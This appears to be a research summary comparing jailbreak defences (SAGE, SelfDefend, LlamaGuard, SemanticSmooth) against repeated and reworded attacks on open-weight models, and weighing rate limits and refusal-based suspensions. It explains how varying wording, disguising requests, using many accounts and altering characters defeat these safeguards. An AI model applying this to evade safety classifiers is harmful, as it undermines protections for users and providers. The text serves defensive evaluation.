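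A defence that gives a fixed verdict isn't always safer. On Gemma and Qwen, SAGE failed on fewer requests than SelfDefend at temperature 1, and on almost none at temperature 0. An operator could therefore keep SAGE and switch to greedy decoding, at least against an attacker who repeats one prompt.

SAGE's effectiveness also depends on the model. Qwen and Gemma explicitly refused in 97.3% of the attempts, but Llama 3.1 refused in only 33.3% and often wrote the requested analysis without reaching a refusal. Changing SAGE's instruction to demand a final verdict or to remove the analysis weakened it on all four models, although Zhang and colleagues had expected each change to help.

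### When the attacker changes the prompt

A classifier gives the same verdict each time it sees the same prompt, but rewording the prompt can change the verdict. In another set of tests on Llama 3.1 8B, attacks on LlamaGuard succeeded for 13 requests when the disguised prompt stayed the same and 57 when its wording changed each time. Rewording made no clear difference against SAGE, where attacks succeeded for 67 requests with the same wording and 74 with changing wording. But when the attacker repeated the requests undisguised, only seven succeeded against SAGE, so the disguise mattered most against SAGE and the variation against LlamaGuard.

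Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two defences, because each resists an attack that defeats the other. LlamaGuard did better against the fixed disguise, and SAGE did better against random text changes, failing on three requests compared with 16 for LlamaGuard. They have not tested the combination. A disguised prompt with changing wording defeats each defence alone and might also defeat both together.

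*SelfDefend* (2024) tests its defence against attackers who adapt to it, including with attacks that target the main model and the checking model separately within one prompt. One of these succeeded against the main model more than 40% of the time and two others more than 70%, but the paper describes the robustness of the whole system as encouraging. Zhang and colleagues got past the defence on 18 to 21 of 100 requests by making repeated attempts.

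SemanticSmooth, another defence Zhang and colleagues tested, paraphrases a request five times and takes a majority vote on the replies. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen, it cut the success rate of single attempts from 50% to 33%. But the number of requests for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded fell by only two on Llama 3.1 and four on Qwen. On Gemma, that number fell from 97 to 54. The defence had an unrealistic advantage in all these tests, because its internal judge saw the original request without the disguise.

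Many of the recorded successes were minor. In the main tests with SAGE, only 24 of the 67 successful requests on Llama 3.1, eight of 22 on Qwen and one of 15 on Gemma produced an answer with useful specifics. Counts this small are also unstable, and a repeat of the Gemma test gave eight successes instead of 15. The study covers only open-weight models and did not measure how much computation the defences use or how often they refuse harmless requests.

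### Limits on retries

Providers can instead limit how often someone may try. Anthropic warned in August 2025 that some customers might get a rate-limit error after sharply increasing their use. Such limits mainly manage load, and there seem to be no published measurements of how well they stop repeated jailbreak attempts. Success rates from other experiments give a rough idea of what a limit could achieve.

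Limiting the number of attempts helps most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, so it works best alongside a defence that makes success rare. With SAGE on Llama 3.1, the disguised prompt succeeded on 4.7% of single attempts and on 67% of requests within 100 attempts, so a strict limit would prevent most of the damage. Without a defence, the same attack usually needed only one or two attempts, and a limit of ten would hardly affect it. Random text changes, by contrast, typically took 11 to 25 attempts to succeed on an undefended model.

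A provider could also count refusals and suspend an account after, say, 20 of them. An attacker whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success would then succeed before the suspension about 18% of the time. With 15 accounts, the attacker would get 300 attempts and succeed about 95% of the time. If each attempt had a 50% chance, one account would almost always be enough.

Exact repeats are easy to detect, and a server could return the same stored reply to each. The attacker would then gain nothing by resending a prompt, though ordinary users could no longer ask for a second version. But the attacker can change a few characters each time. Zhang and colleagues tried to make such variants identical by standardising characters, capitalisation and spacing. All 100 variants of each request remained different, so a filter comparing the standardised text would have recognised no repeats.
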